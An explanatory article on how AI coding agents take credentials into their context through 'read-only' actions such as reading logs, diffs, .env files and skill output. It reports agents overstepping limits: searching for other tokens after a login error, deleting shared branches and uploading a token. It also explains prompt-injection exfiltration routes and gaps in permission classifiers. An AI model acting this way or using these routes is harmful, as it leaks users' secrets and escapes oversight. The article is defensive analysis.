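# Why read-only actions are not safe for AI agents that take secrets into their context

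## How an agent reads, and what happens to what it has read

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling software tools and reading their results. Programmers use agents to find bugs, edit code and run tests, and office workers use them to search mail or query a database. Much of this work is reading. To repair one function, an agent may first open the files around it, search for other uses of it and look through old error messages, none of which alters the code. Many products therefore let such read-only actions run unchecked. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched with a rule that allowed reads but required approval for writes, shell commands and network access, according to the company's *How we contain Claude across products*.

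Some of the text an agent reads contains secrets. A secret, or credential, is a value that gives access to whoever holds it, such as a password, a private key, or an API key (the string a program sends when it uses another company's service). The way the loop handles text determines what happens to a secret after the agent reads it.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself turns text into more text and cannot open a file. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." To use a tool, the model emits a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names the tool and gives the arguments. Ordinary software, called the harness, applies the permission rules, carries out the request and feeds the results back to the model. The model never receives a tool's code, only the developer's description of the tool and whatever it returned.

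Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the machine and the user's message.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call.
3. If the model has returned a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
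4. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, which produces its next step from the whole of it.

The cycle stops when the model replies to the user without calling a tool. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks for failing tests to be fixed. Over four rounds, the model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source and reruns the tests, then reports in a text-only reply that all three pass.

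The last step on the list matters most for secrets. The Codex harness resends the entire history with each request instead of relying on the provider to remember it, so every old prompt forms the exact beginning of the new one. If a session takes forty requests and a tool result arrives after the third, that result goes to the model thirty-seven times, whether or not the later steps have anything to do with it, unless the harness shortens the history. Bolin acknowledges that the traffic grows with the square of the conversation's length. Caching saves the provider much of the repeated computation, but the text stays in the prompt.

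A model's context window is everything it can draw on at a given step. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", as distinct from the text the model trained on, and includes in it the instructions, the tool descriptions, every message, every tool result and the reply in progress. Its size is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model processes. Several current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have a window of a million tokens. The window does not reset between rounds, so a file the agent opened in the first minute of a session can still be there hours later.

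When a long session runs out of room, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. In Claude Code, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but detailed instructions from early on may be lost, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A password in an old tool result may or may not survive. In Codex, the shortened history includes an encrypted item, so a user cannot tell by reading the history whether the password is still there.

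An agent can also start a subagent, a helper with its own context window, which returns only its final response to the main agent. If the subagent reads a secret and leaves it out of that response, the main agent never receives it.

The harness usually also stores a transcript of the session, with the tool calls and their results. Claude Code writes the transcript to a plain text file on the user's machine and by default deletes it after 30 days. Users can resume a session from its transcript, which restores the full context, including the files the agent had read.

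### Credentials that work for any holder

Most of the secrets an agent is likely to encounter are bearer credentials. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for one common kind of access token, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same way as anyone else who has it. The holder doesn't have to prove anything further, such as control of a cryptographic key.

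The standard is about tokens, but plain passwords and API keys work in much the same way. A server lets in whoever sends the correct value, though some servers also require a second check, such as on the network the request comes from. Private keys are a partial exception. The owner uses the key to sign a challenge and never sends the key itself, so someone who listens in on the exchange learns nothing reusable. But someone who has read the key file can sign just as the owner can.

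A copy of a bearer credential works as well as the original, and copying it doesn't stop the original from working, so the owner may not notice. An expiry date limits how long a copy works. The sample token that Jones and Hardt give lasts one hour, but a database password in a scheduled job doesn't expire unless somebody sets an expiry date.

Jones and Hardt also advised developers not to put tokens in web addresses if they could avoid it, partly because software is likely to log the address. Database addresses can expose secrets in the same way, since many programs accept the user name and password as part of the address.

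### A key in a program and a key in a prompt

Ordinary programs hold keys in memory all the time, so what changes when an agent has one in its context? *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional arrangement as confining a secret to a secrets manager (a service that stores credentials and releases them to approved software) and a few trusted processes. Specific lines of code load the key and others send it, so a reviewer can follow the variable between them. Programs still leak keys, often by printing them to a log, but the leak happens at a specific line, which a programmer can fix.

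A key in a context window is a handful of tokens among many thousands, and the model computes each later output from all of them together. It can therefore repeat the key in any later output, including a reply, a code comment, a command or a message to another agent. Most outputs won't call for the key, but nobody can rule out its appearance by reading the harness's source code, because that depends on the model's computation.

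One Codex session can contain both arrangements. The harness needs a credential to call the provider's server, and it sends that credential in a header of the web request. The server builds the prompt from the body of the request, so the model never reads the harness's credential. If the agent then opens a settings file that contains another key, the harness sends that key in the body, as part of the prompt.

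Text that enters an agent's context goes to other places besides the model. Kenney and colleagues write that a key can end up in conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. They all work at Corvic AI, and their paper evaluates the company's own product for keeping credentials away from models, so they benefit if the problem looks serious. Still, vendors' manuals confirm much of the list. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that if a command prints a credential, the value goes into the transcript, where only the operating system's file permissions protect it.

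The prompt is also sent to the model, which for most users runs on the provider's computers. The connection is encrypted, but the provider may keep the prompt after it arrives. In May 2026, the standard retention period for Claude Code's commercial customers was 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, with a zero-retention option for some organisations. The period was five years for consumers who let the company use their data to improve its models. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines avoids this copy.

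### The nightly job

Take an invented case. A company runs a job every night that copies the day's orders into a reporting system. One morning the copy is missing, and an employee asks an agent to find out why. The agent can read files on the server, and it can post to websites on the employee's behalf. The job keeps a log of a few hundred lines, and whoever wrote the job had it print the full database address whenever a connection failed. Near the end of the log stands this line:

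`connection to report_job:not-a-real-password@orders-db dropped, no retry`

The user name comes before the colon, the password runs from there to the @ sign, and the name of the database server follows.

| Step | What happens | What the context window holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee asks why the job failed. | Instructions, tool descriptions and the question |
| 2 | The model requests a read of the log. | The same, plus a tool call that contains only the file's name |
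| 3 | The harness reads the log and appends it. | The same, plus the whole log, password included |
| 4 | The model explains that the connection dropped and that an open-source library used by the job failed to reconnect. | The same, plus an explanation that does not mention the password |
| 5 | The employee asks for a bug report on the library's public website. | The same, plus the new request |
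| 6 | The model drafts the report and requests a tool call to post it. | The same, plus a draft that may or may not quote the line from the log |

The password entered the context at step 3 because the harness appended the log text it found. Nobody had asked for the password, and the diagnosis required only the part of that line showing that the connection had dropped without a retry. The password then went to the provider with the next request, and into the transcript.

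The explanation in step 4 gives no hint that the agent has seen a password, so an employee who reads only that has no particular reason to think of one when asking for the bug report a few minutes later. But the model writes the report from everything in the window. People who maintain software like to have the exact error message, and here that message is the line with the password in it. A careful model would mask the value, as a careful employee would, but nothing in the loop as described makes it do so.

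In Claude Code each new session starts with a fresh context window, so if the employee had started a new session for the bug report, the context would not have contained the password at first. The password would have returned as soon as the agent reopened the log to get the error message right. If the employee had instead put the report off for a week and then resumed the old session, the log would have returned with the rest of the conversation.

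### Prompt injection and exfiltration

Nobody in the nightly job example means any harm, but an outsider could plant instructions in the log if it also records text that outsiders supply, such as customers' names. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. The trick can work because current models, he writes, "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data" in a prompt.

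Exfiltration is the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it. *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), uses the wording of the US standards agency NIST, "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". Under either definition, exfiltration can happen without anyone trying to steal the data. If the bug report is posted with the password in it, that is exfiltration, because the employee authorised only the report and anyone who visits the page can copy the password.

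## What "read-only" promises and what it leaves out

The agent in the nightly job example didn't change any files on the server when it opened the log. Many permission systems would therefore have allowed the read without asking the employee. But the read still put the password in the agent's context window, and from there the password could reach a public website.

A read-only action returns information and is not meant to change files, services or settings. Products define it similarly. The open-source program safe-chains, which approves shell commands for coding agents, allows those that inspect or display information "without modifying files, state, or external systems", according to its *Security* document. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes its ReadOnlyAccess policy as one without "mutating functions like create or delete". Neither definition limits what information the action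 returns or where that information may go next.

People also use "read-only" for two different things. Read-only access is a limit on an account, so an agent that logs in to a database with a read-only account cannot delete a table. A read-only action is a single step that the harness has classed as changing nothing, and the agent may still be free to write, send and delete in its next step.

### Integrity and confidentiality

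Security engineers distinguish integrity (nobody alters data without authorization) from confidentiality (nobody learns it without authorization). Either can fail without the other. A vandal who wipes an encrypted disk destroys the data without reading it. If a visitor photographs a password written in a notebook, the password is no longer confidential, even though the notebook is unchanged.

"Read-only" access protects the integrity of data but not its confidentiality. An accountant with read-only access to a payroll database can still see everyone's salary. The safe-chains documentation lists information disclosure among the things the program does not prevent, because a command that only reads can read a private key, which the model provider would then receive. The program's developers recommend a separate rule to block the folders where people usually keep credentials.

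### The argument for unchecked reads

The reasoning behind unchecked reads has three steps:

1. A read-only action changes no state.
2. An action that changes no state does no harm.
3. So a read-only action needs no check.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fixed allowlist of tools that cannot modify state, which the agent can use without review. The agent can also edit files inside the project without review. All other actions go to a reviewer, because Anthropic considers only these to have "real downside potential".

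An agent's context window is a kind of state, and a read adds to it. Opening the log left the file unchanged and changed almost nothing on the server, which may have recorded that someone opened it. But it changed a good deal about what the agent could disclose.

Much the same happens when an employee reads a password, which is why companies consider what each employee may see before giving them an account. An agent often inherits its user's access, so nobody makes that decision separately for the agent. Each action is then checked only for whether it is a read or a write, and reads are allowed.

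An action can do harm without changing any state. Someone who copies a customer list or a patient's file without permission breaches confidentiality but changes nothing. If the copied text is a credential, whoever holds it may be able to change things later.

Disclosure is also hard to reverse, so a permission system that ranked actions by how hard they are to undo would rank some reads above most edits. Anthropic justifies unreviewed edits inside the project partly on the grounds that programmers can inspect them through version control, which records each change to the code and lets a user restore the old text. The owner of a leaked password can cancel it, but only after finding out about the leak, and cannot take back anything that somebody has already used it to read.

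Harnesses can miss this leak partly because they usually judge actions one at a time, and the leak comes from a combination of actions. A check on the nightly job's first step would correctly find that reading a log changes nothing, and a check on the last step would correctly find that the employee had asked for a bug report.

A better argument for unchecked reads is that a read by itself tells no outsider anything, so only what the agent sends needs a check. This argument depends on that check being reliable. It also leaves out the copies that the harness sends to the provider and saves in the transcript without any further action by the agent.

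### Which reads coding agents allow

Claude Code now has several permission modes. In Manual mode, the user approves most edits, shell commands and network access. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic, auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by late November 2026.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists "Reads only" as what the agent can do without asking in Manual mode, the strictest setting for a user who wants to review every action. The mode for locked-down automatic runs refuses anything that would otherwise prompt the user, but it lets the agent read files in its working folder. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* adds that a built-in set of shell commands counts as read-only and runs without a prompt in every mode. Users cannot edit the set, but they can write rules that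 force a prompt or block a command.

In auto mode, the harness takes each action through a fixed order:

1. It applies the user's own rules that allow, block or require a prompt.
2. It approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder, with a few exceptions.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier.

The classifier therefore does not review an ordinary file read. The requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier include the user's messages and the agent's other tool calls, but leave out read-only lookups and all tool results. Anthropic omits these so that hostile text in a file cannot manipulate the classifier. But if the agent reads a password in a log and then drafts a bug report that includes it, the classifier has to recognise the password from the draft alone. A separate scanner examines tool results before the agent gets them, but it looks for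 planted instructions.

The classifier's default rules block actions that would print a live credential into the transcript or a file. They allow the agent to read `.env`, a settings file where programmers commonly keep API keys, and to send a credential to the service it belongs to. Allowing the read is practical, because an agent that tests a program often needs the program's settings. But the contents of `.env` come back as a tool result, so any key in the file ends up in the context window and the transcript, even though the first rule is meant to keep credentials out of the transcript.

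Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens it might use. Anthropic lists this among the actions that auto mode should block. But text search is on the allowlist of tools that skip the classifier, so the classifier may never check a search limited to files.

Claude Code limits reading mainly by location. In Manual mode, the agent's file tools need approval to read anything outside the folder where the user started the session, according to Anthropic. In auto mode, the first such read prompts the user, who can either keep allowing outside reads and not see the prompt again, or block them all from then on. In background sessions and other unattended runs, the read goes ahead without a prompt unless the user has already blocked outside reads. This gives some protection to a private key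 in the user's home folder, but none to a `.env` file in the project folder, where the agent is supposed to work.

Other developers make the same distinction. The software that runs Docker's agent labels each tool call "safe", "destructive" or "unknown", and treats tools annotated as read-only as safe. It has no label for a call that discloses a password without changing anything. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic similarly included a command that displays a file's contents among the "safe commands" that ran automatically.

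To make sure that a command cannot write, the safe-chains program splits a compound command into its parts and approves it only if every part passes. It also examines commands nested inside other commands, and automated tests confirm that it rejects options it does not recognise. These checks strengthen the integrity promise, but they do not address whether the file being displayed contains a key.

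### How Kubernetes and AWS divide up reading

Administrators of large computer systems faced the same question before coding agents existed, and two widely used systems, Kubernetes and AWS, distinguish between kinds of reading. Kubernetes runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. AWS rents out computing and storage.

| Permission | What the holder can read | What the holder cannot read |
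|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes `view` role | Most objects in one section of the cluster | Secrets, and the rules on who may do what |
| AWS ReadOnlyAccess | Resources and their settings, and the data in storage services | Nothing that the policy's description singles out |
| AWS ViewOnlyAccess | Lists of resources and basic facts about them | The contents of the resources |

None of the three lets the holder create or delete anything, so if permissions were divided only into read and write, all three would be the same permission.

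A Kubernetes Secret is an object for holding credentials. Some of these credentials belong to service accounts, the identities under which programs use the cluster. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that anyone who can read the Secrets in a section of the cluster can act as any service account there, which it calls "a form of privilege escalation". The read-only `view` role excludes Secrets for that reason. The `edit` role, which allows changes, includes access to Secrets, and the guide warns that its holders can gain the powers of any service account in that section.

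AWS made a different choice. Its documentation warns, in a notice marked "Important", that holders of ReadOnlyAccess can also read the data in storage services, and later points administrators who do not want this to ViewOnlyAccess. Alestic's *AWS IAM "ReadOnlyAccess" Managed Policy Is Too Permissive (For Us)* (2015) describes how the company Campus Explorer relied on the policy for its read-only roles. The company wanted users of those roles to see which resources were active and how they fitted together, but not read sensitive data. Amazon and Campus Explorer meant slightly different things by "read-only", and the post does not accuse Amazon of a mistake.

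A harness for coding agents could borrow the idea, but not easily. Kubernetes can leave out credentials because it has a specific object type for them. The `view` role will still show a password that a programmer pastes into an ordinary settings object. Files on a laptop have no such type, so a harness has to go by the file's name and location or look inside. The AWS division between a resource and its contents is simpler to copy, and it would suit an agent that only has to list a company's databases. It would not have helped with the nightly job, because the cause of the failure was in the contents of the log.

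### A web fetch sends as well as reads

To fetch a web page, a program sends the website a request containing the page's address. The part of the address after the site's name can hold almost any text. Search engines, for example, usually receive a person's search words this way. The request changes nothing on the site except the server's log, so it meets the usual definitions of read-only. But the site's operator receives all the text in the address, so if an agent includes text from a file it has read, it sends that part of the file to the operator.

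In auto mode, Anthropic sends web fetches to the classifier instead of treating them as ordinary reads. Anthropic tested the classifier on a thousand synthetic exfiltration attempts, some of which embedded credentials in web addresses. But the default rules still list "read-only HTTP requests" among the things the classifier should allow, while another rule blocks sending sensitive data to outside addresses. To apply both rules, the classifier has to consider what a request contains, because the read-only label doesn't show whether the request carries sensitive data.

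Exceptions for trusted websites have proved risky. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), an entry in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws, the product had pre-approved every page on one well-known site, including pages outsiders controlled. An attacker who got text into the agent's context could have directed it to fetch pages there in a pattern that carried out data, including files and command output, without prompting the user. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163, and the entry lists no known exploitation.

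The severity rating in that entry gives the flaw a high impact on confidentiality but none on integrity or availability (whether systems keep working). The agent would have given away its user's files through fetches that were fully read-only.

Opening a file can send a network request. On Windows, a file path can point to another computer, and the operating system contacts that computer when a program tries to open the file. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now asks the user before it reads from a network path, even if a user's rule would otherwise allow it.

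### Reads that lead to writes

Some credentials let their holder make changes, so a read that returns one can lead to a write. In an extreme example from the Kubernetes guide, an administrator who doesn't want to manage permissions gives every service account full control of the cluster. The guide strongly discourages this and warns that any user with read access to Secrets would then also have full access to the cluster.

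In a less extreme case, `report_job`, the account in the nightly job, might have permission to change the day's orders when it only needs to read them, perhaps because this saved time for whoever created it. Anyone who has the line from the log and can connect to the database could then change orders. The harness might apply strict rules to the agent's own edits, but the database doesn't enforce those rules and accepts the password. Anthropic lists using a credential that an agent "happened to find" among the typical ways in which a well-meaning agent goes further than its user would approve.

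The read-only label can also weaken other protections. If a harness skips its file path check for commands with that label, the agent can read files the user had put off limits.

Users of Claude Code can set rules that forbid reads of particular files, and these override any rules that allow those reads. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rules cover the agent's own file tools and the file commands that the harness recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself. To stop every program from reading a file, Anthropic recommends its sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict what commands can reach.

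### What read-only access does achieve

Read-only access is still useful. Anthropic records in its internal incident log that one agent deleted code branches from a shared server after misreading an instruction, and that another tried to alter the structure of a live database. Read-only accounts would have blocked both actions, even if the agents had poor judgement and no reviewer was watching.

Anthropic argues on this basis that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database "far more broadly" than one that can write to live systems. This is right about the risk of destruction, but how broadly the agent can be deployed depends on what the database contains, since an agent that cannot alter a table of customers can still read every row. The same incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Read-only access to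 the place where the token was stored would not have prevented the upload.

The other good argument for letting reads through is that prompting for them would make users less careful. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. This fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch, even though reads already ran without a prompt. An agent may open dozens of files to fix one bug, and if each required approval, users would pay even less attention to a request to delete something.

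A permission prompt before each read would also be a poor way to catch secrets. The user has to answer before the agent opens the file, and often knows no more about its contents than the agent does. The employee in the nightly job example had asked why the job failed. If a prompt had appeared for permission to read the job's log, the employee would reasonably have said yes.

### What remains of the argument

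There are strong arguments against asking a person about every read and for using read-only accounts to limit damage, but these are not reasons to leave reads unchecked. For instance, a filter can examine a result before it enters the context without taking up the user's attention.

Unchecked reads are reasonable when the agent cannot reach any secrets. They are also reasonable when the agent cannot use a secret or pass it on, if the user accepts the copies held by the provider and in the transcript. The original argument left out both conditions.

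Anthropic's sandbox lets commands read files and write inside the workspace, but denies them network access by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent. The freedom to read depends on the network restriction, and Anthropic did not justify it by saying that reads are harmless. It explained in 2025 that without limits on the network, an agent under an attacker's control could send out private keys, and that without limits on files, the agent could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

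With no network access except the harness's connection to the model, the employee's agent could still have read the log and explained why the job failed, but the password could not have reached the library's public website. For the agent to file the bug report, the employee would have had to open a connection to that website while the password was still in the context window.

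## How secrets arrive through logs, diffs, manifests and configuration dumps

In the nightly job example, the agent found a password in a log it had opened for an ordinary reason. Credentials also turn up in many other places that an agent has good reason to read. Some are there by design, because a program needs a password to log in to a database. Others are left over from old debugging or from a mistake that somebody thought they had fixed.

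### Logs and error messages

Programmers write log messages to diagnose failures, when the log may be the only evidence they have. Detail helps, so they often print whatever data the program was using, such as the address it tried to reach, the request it sent or the settings it started with. Any of these can contain a credential.

An agent reads logs when someone asks it why a program failed. It usually has to read more than it needs, because it can't tell which line matters until it has seen the others. In coding work, many of these logs come from automated build services such as GitHub Actions, which can run a project's tests on GitHub's machines after every change. A programmer may hand the log of a failed test to an agent. GitHub replaces the secrets that the project has registered with asterisks, but it can only mask values it knows about. If a programmer pasted a password into a test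 script and the script prints it, the log will normally show it in full.

Command output can carry a secret in the same way. *SlotGuard* (2026), which presents a tool for removing private details from what agents send to model providers, gives an example from an audit of real session logs. A debugging command listed the programs running on a machine and the command that started each one. One of those commands contained a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, as a fallback in case the usual setting was missing. The key went into the transcript with the rest of the list, although no user had typed it.

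Agents also produce their own logs. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) examines a family of agents whose gateway, the component that handles their tool calls, writes every call to a file unmasked, including any passwords the call contains. In one of the paper's test scenarios, a user who is troubleshooting asks the agent which calls it made recently. The agent reads the file and repeats a password in its reply. This can happen in a new session, after the context window that first held the password is gone.

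### Diffs and version history

A diff lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file, including removed lines. Most programmers keep their versions in Git, a program that stores a project's history as a series of saved changes called commits. Copying a project normally copies its whole history too.

Suppose a programmer commits a script that contains an API key, then deletes the key in a later commit. The repository's history still contains the old version. The diff for the later commit also shows the key, on a line marked with a minus sign, so anyone who reviews that change, even to confirm that the key is gone, will see it.

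Agents read diffs to review or describe a colleague's change. They also read older history, sometimes years back, to find which change introduced a bug. Neither task involves credentials, and the user may not know that the history contains any. A clean scan of the current files doesn't rule them out. Endor Labs, which sells code security tools, warns that a scanner that reads only a project's default branch will miss secrets in the project's history.

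An old key can still be used if its owner hasn't cancelled it, and owners often haven't. Kenney and colleagues cite research that found many secrets on public GitHub still worked long after programmers committed them. Cancelling a key takes more work than deleting the line that contains it, because the owner has to find every program that uses the key and give each one a replacement.

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, publishes the best-known counts. For 2024, it found at least one secret in 4.61 per cent of the 69.6 million public repositories (stored projects, with their histories) that it scanned. Kenney and colleagues caution that this is a vendor's measurement and not a census, because the result depends on what the detectors recognise and how the company treats duplicates. The yearly totals support their caution. GitGuardian counted 23.8 million new secrets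 for 2024 and 28.65 million for 2025. According to Endor Labs, it described this as a rise of 34 per cent, but the two published totals differ by only about a fifth, presumably because the company recounted 2024 under newer rules. The figures also cover public code, while many coding agents work on private code.

### Deployment manifests and state files

A deployment manifest is a text file that describes which programs a system should run and with what settings. In Kubernetes, a manifest can describe almost any object in the cluster, including the Secret objects that hold credentials. The values in a Secret usually appear in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone can decode Base64 without a key, though it can look like encryption. A manifest can also contain a program's settings directly, and a programmer may put a password there in plain text.

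When a program fails to start in the cluster, the manifest is one of the first things an agent will read, because a wrong setting is a likely cause. The Kubernetes `view` role prevents its holders from reading Secrets through the cluster, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading a password in a manifest file in the project folder. A company could therefore set its agent's Kubernetes permissions carefully and still leave the same password on disk next to the code. Teams can prevent this by encrypting secret values before they commit the manifest, or by storing the values elsewhere and putting only their names in the file.

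An agent may also find secrets in state files. Terraform, for example, creates cloud resources, such as servers and databases, from a written description. It records what it has created in a state file so that it can work out what has changed on the next run. If Terraform set a database's password, the state file will usually contain that password in plain text. Marking a value as sensitive hides it in Terraform's normal output, but not in the state file. Recent versions also support values that Terraform does not save at all, but programmers have to choose to use them.

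An agent usually opens a state file to investigate unexpected behavior in Terraform. For instance, Terraform may plan to delete and rebuild a database that nobody meant to change. To find out why, the agent has to compare the configuration with the state file. The state file often covers many resources, so investigating one database can bring the passwords of several others into the context window.

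GitHub Actions workflow files are safer to read when they refer to each secret by name, as GitHub intends. GitHub then supplies the value only when the job runs, so an agent can repair the file without receiving any of the secrets.

### Configuration files and environment variables

Unlike a log, a `.env` file is supposed to contain secrets. Programmers usually tell Git to ignore it so that they don't publish it with the code, but an agent working in the programmer's own copy of the project can still open it.

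Docker describes an ordinary task in which a programmer asks an agent to connect a program to an outside service, and the agent opens `.env` to find the key's name. The value is on the same line, so it enters the agent's context too. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends committing only a template, which can list the names without the real values. The template would be enough for this task, but not for investigating a failed login, where the fault may be in the value itself, such as a missing character.

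An environment variable is a named value that a program receives from the operating system when it starts. Programmers often supply keys this way to avoid writing them to disk, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* calls an environment variable "an injection mechanism, not a place of safety." NVIDIA considers the practice reasonable when only the programmer's own code runs in the same container (an isolated environment for running programs). An agent that can run commands in that container can display the variables.

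The harness can fill those variables without the user's knowledge. Goldberg reports in *From .env to Leakage* that Claude Code loaded `.env` files from the project folder into its own memory without asking. A user discovered this when his login failed because Claude Code had picked up a network setting from one of his project files. Goldberg's company, Knostic, sells a product that guards against such leaks, and his post sometimes treats loading a secret as nearly the same thing as exposing it, though a value in the harness's memory is not in the prompt. But programs often pass their environment variables on to the programs they start, so a later command that prints them could bring the value into the context.

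An agent may print its environment variables for a routine reason, such as an error message about a missing setting. Checking one variable would be enough, but listing them all is just as easy, and the list includes any credentials stored there. A developer's machine can hold several. When GitGuardian analysed 6,943 machines that attackers had infected in a campaign called Shai-Hulud 2, it counted 33,185 unique secrets, nearly five per machine, though some may have been stored outside environment variables. The problem isn't limited to developers' own computers, since 59 per cent of the infected machines were servers that build and test software automatically.

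In November 2026, TechRadar reported that a coding assistant doing a routine code review could not find its configuration file, so it collected all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords (Udinmwen, 2026, *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*). According to the article's headline, the assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions and admitted leaking production passwords and tokens for a human resources system.

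TechRadar's account is the only evidence for this, and it may have come from a vendor. The article is tagged NordLayer. A month earlier, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) described that company's monitoring product, which shows a firm's AI tools, prompts and agents in one view. "Leaked" could mean that the passwords reached the model provider and the transcript, or that the agent also sent them elsewhere. The assistant's confession doesn't settle which, because a model can misreport what it did. The session transcripts would be better evidence.

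In its summary, TechRadar complains that agents "lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings". The way sessions work would explain at least the lack of memory. If a user objects in one session to the agent reading a whole configuration file, the objection will not be in the next session's context unless somebody has saved it where the harness will load it.

### Settings files for agent tools

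Agents also add files to the project folder and the user's home folder, and some of these files contain credentials. According to Anthropic, one of Claude Code's configuration files holds the user's login session and the settings for outside tools. Claude Code also keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files, so a key the user deletes from the current version can remain in a backup for a while.

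The outside tools usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving agents access to other software. A small program called an MCP server might, for example, let an agent search a company's list of reported bugs. Most MCP servers need a credential for the service they connect to. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88 per cent required credentials and 53 per cent relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, a standard that can issue short-lived tokens.

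Users often paste fixed keys into a settings file, and some quickstart guides tell them to. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 (about 9 per cent) were valid. An agent would open such a file if a tool stopped connecting and the user asked for help.

A second kind of settings file records what the agent may do without asking. According to Anthropic, Claude Code creates one in the project folder the first time a user answers a permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again". Lakera, a security company, found that Claude Code saves the exact text of the approved command, so any password in the command is copied into the file.

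Some of these files have become public. The security firm Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 GitHub repositories, according to Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*. News reports break down the total differently, so 2,539 is the safer figure to use. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and 1,160 in version history, shared settings and stored transcripts. The headline of Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of public copies of the file.

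Lakera surveyed about 46,500 published software packages and found the settings file in 428 of them, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Credentials appeared in 33 of those files, from 30 packages. That is roughly one in 13 of the settings files, but fewer than one in a thousand of the packages surveyed.

Secrets can also arrive through instruction files, which are notes that a programmer writes for the agent, such as how to run the tests. The harness typically adds these files to the prompt at the start of a session. *The New .env*, from the security vendor Radware, found working credentials for paid and private services in such files, including API keys and complete database addresses with passwords. In two-thirds of the repositories with a leak of this kind, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation, which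 suggests that people wrote these keys down specifically for the agent. A key in an instruction file can be in the context window from the first request, before the agent has read anything, so a check on the agent's reads would not catch it.

### Printed output in agent skills

The largest study of how credentials reach an agent's context concerns skills. A skill is a package that teaches an agent to do a particular job, such as collecting data from websites. It consists of written instructions, which the harness adds to the prompt, and usually some scripts for the agent to run. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, the researchers took a snapshot of the marketplace SkillsMP on 12 February 2026. It contained 170,226 skills. They drew a random sample of 17,022, one in ten, and narrowed it down in stages:

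1. A keyword search for terms such as "token" and for the typical beginnings of API keys left 8,679 skills.
2. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, left 3,156. For the scripts, the researchers kept cases where a credential went directly into a command that prints, saves or sends data. For the written instructions, they looked for wording about handling credentials and for signs of manipulation.
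3. Test runs left 1,427 skills that showed at least one suspicious sign.
4. Three of the researchers reviewed each of these by hand and confirmed 520.

For the test runs, the researchers installed each skill in an isolated container with Claude Code on its default settings. They put mock credentials in environment variables, configuration files and the skill's login options, each with a unique marker for tracing. They ran each skill three times on a task from its description and three times on material that contained hostile instructions. They flagged a skill if a credential showed up where it shouldn't in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the hostile ones.

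The final review compared each skill's behavior with its documentation. A skill that sends a key to the service it is documented to use is working properly, and the review set aside 907 skills as benign. Of the other 520 skills, 437 leaked secrets through negligence and 83 were malicious. These 520 skills had 1,708 separate issues, 1,371 from negligence and 337 from malice.

Most of the negligence involved print statements. Programmers often add them to check values while testing a script, and some forget to remove them before publishing. One skill for Google Workspace, for example, printed the user's access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones. This does little harm on a programmer's own screen, but when an agent runs the script, the harness returns the printed tokens to the model as part of the tool result.

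The study's best-known figure, 73.5 per cent, is the share of printed output among the issues due to negligence. The share looks quite different with other denominators:

| Printed output as a share of | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Issues due to negligence | 1,007 of 1,371 | 73.5% |
| All issues, including malicious ones | 1,007 of 1,708 | 59% |
| Skills that leaked through negligence | 352 of 437 | 80.5% |
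| All skills in the sample | 352 of 17,022 | 2.1% |

The remaining negligence issues were credentials written into the code or documentation (249), passed in exposed places such as command lines and web addresses (110), or left in files such as command histories (5).

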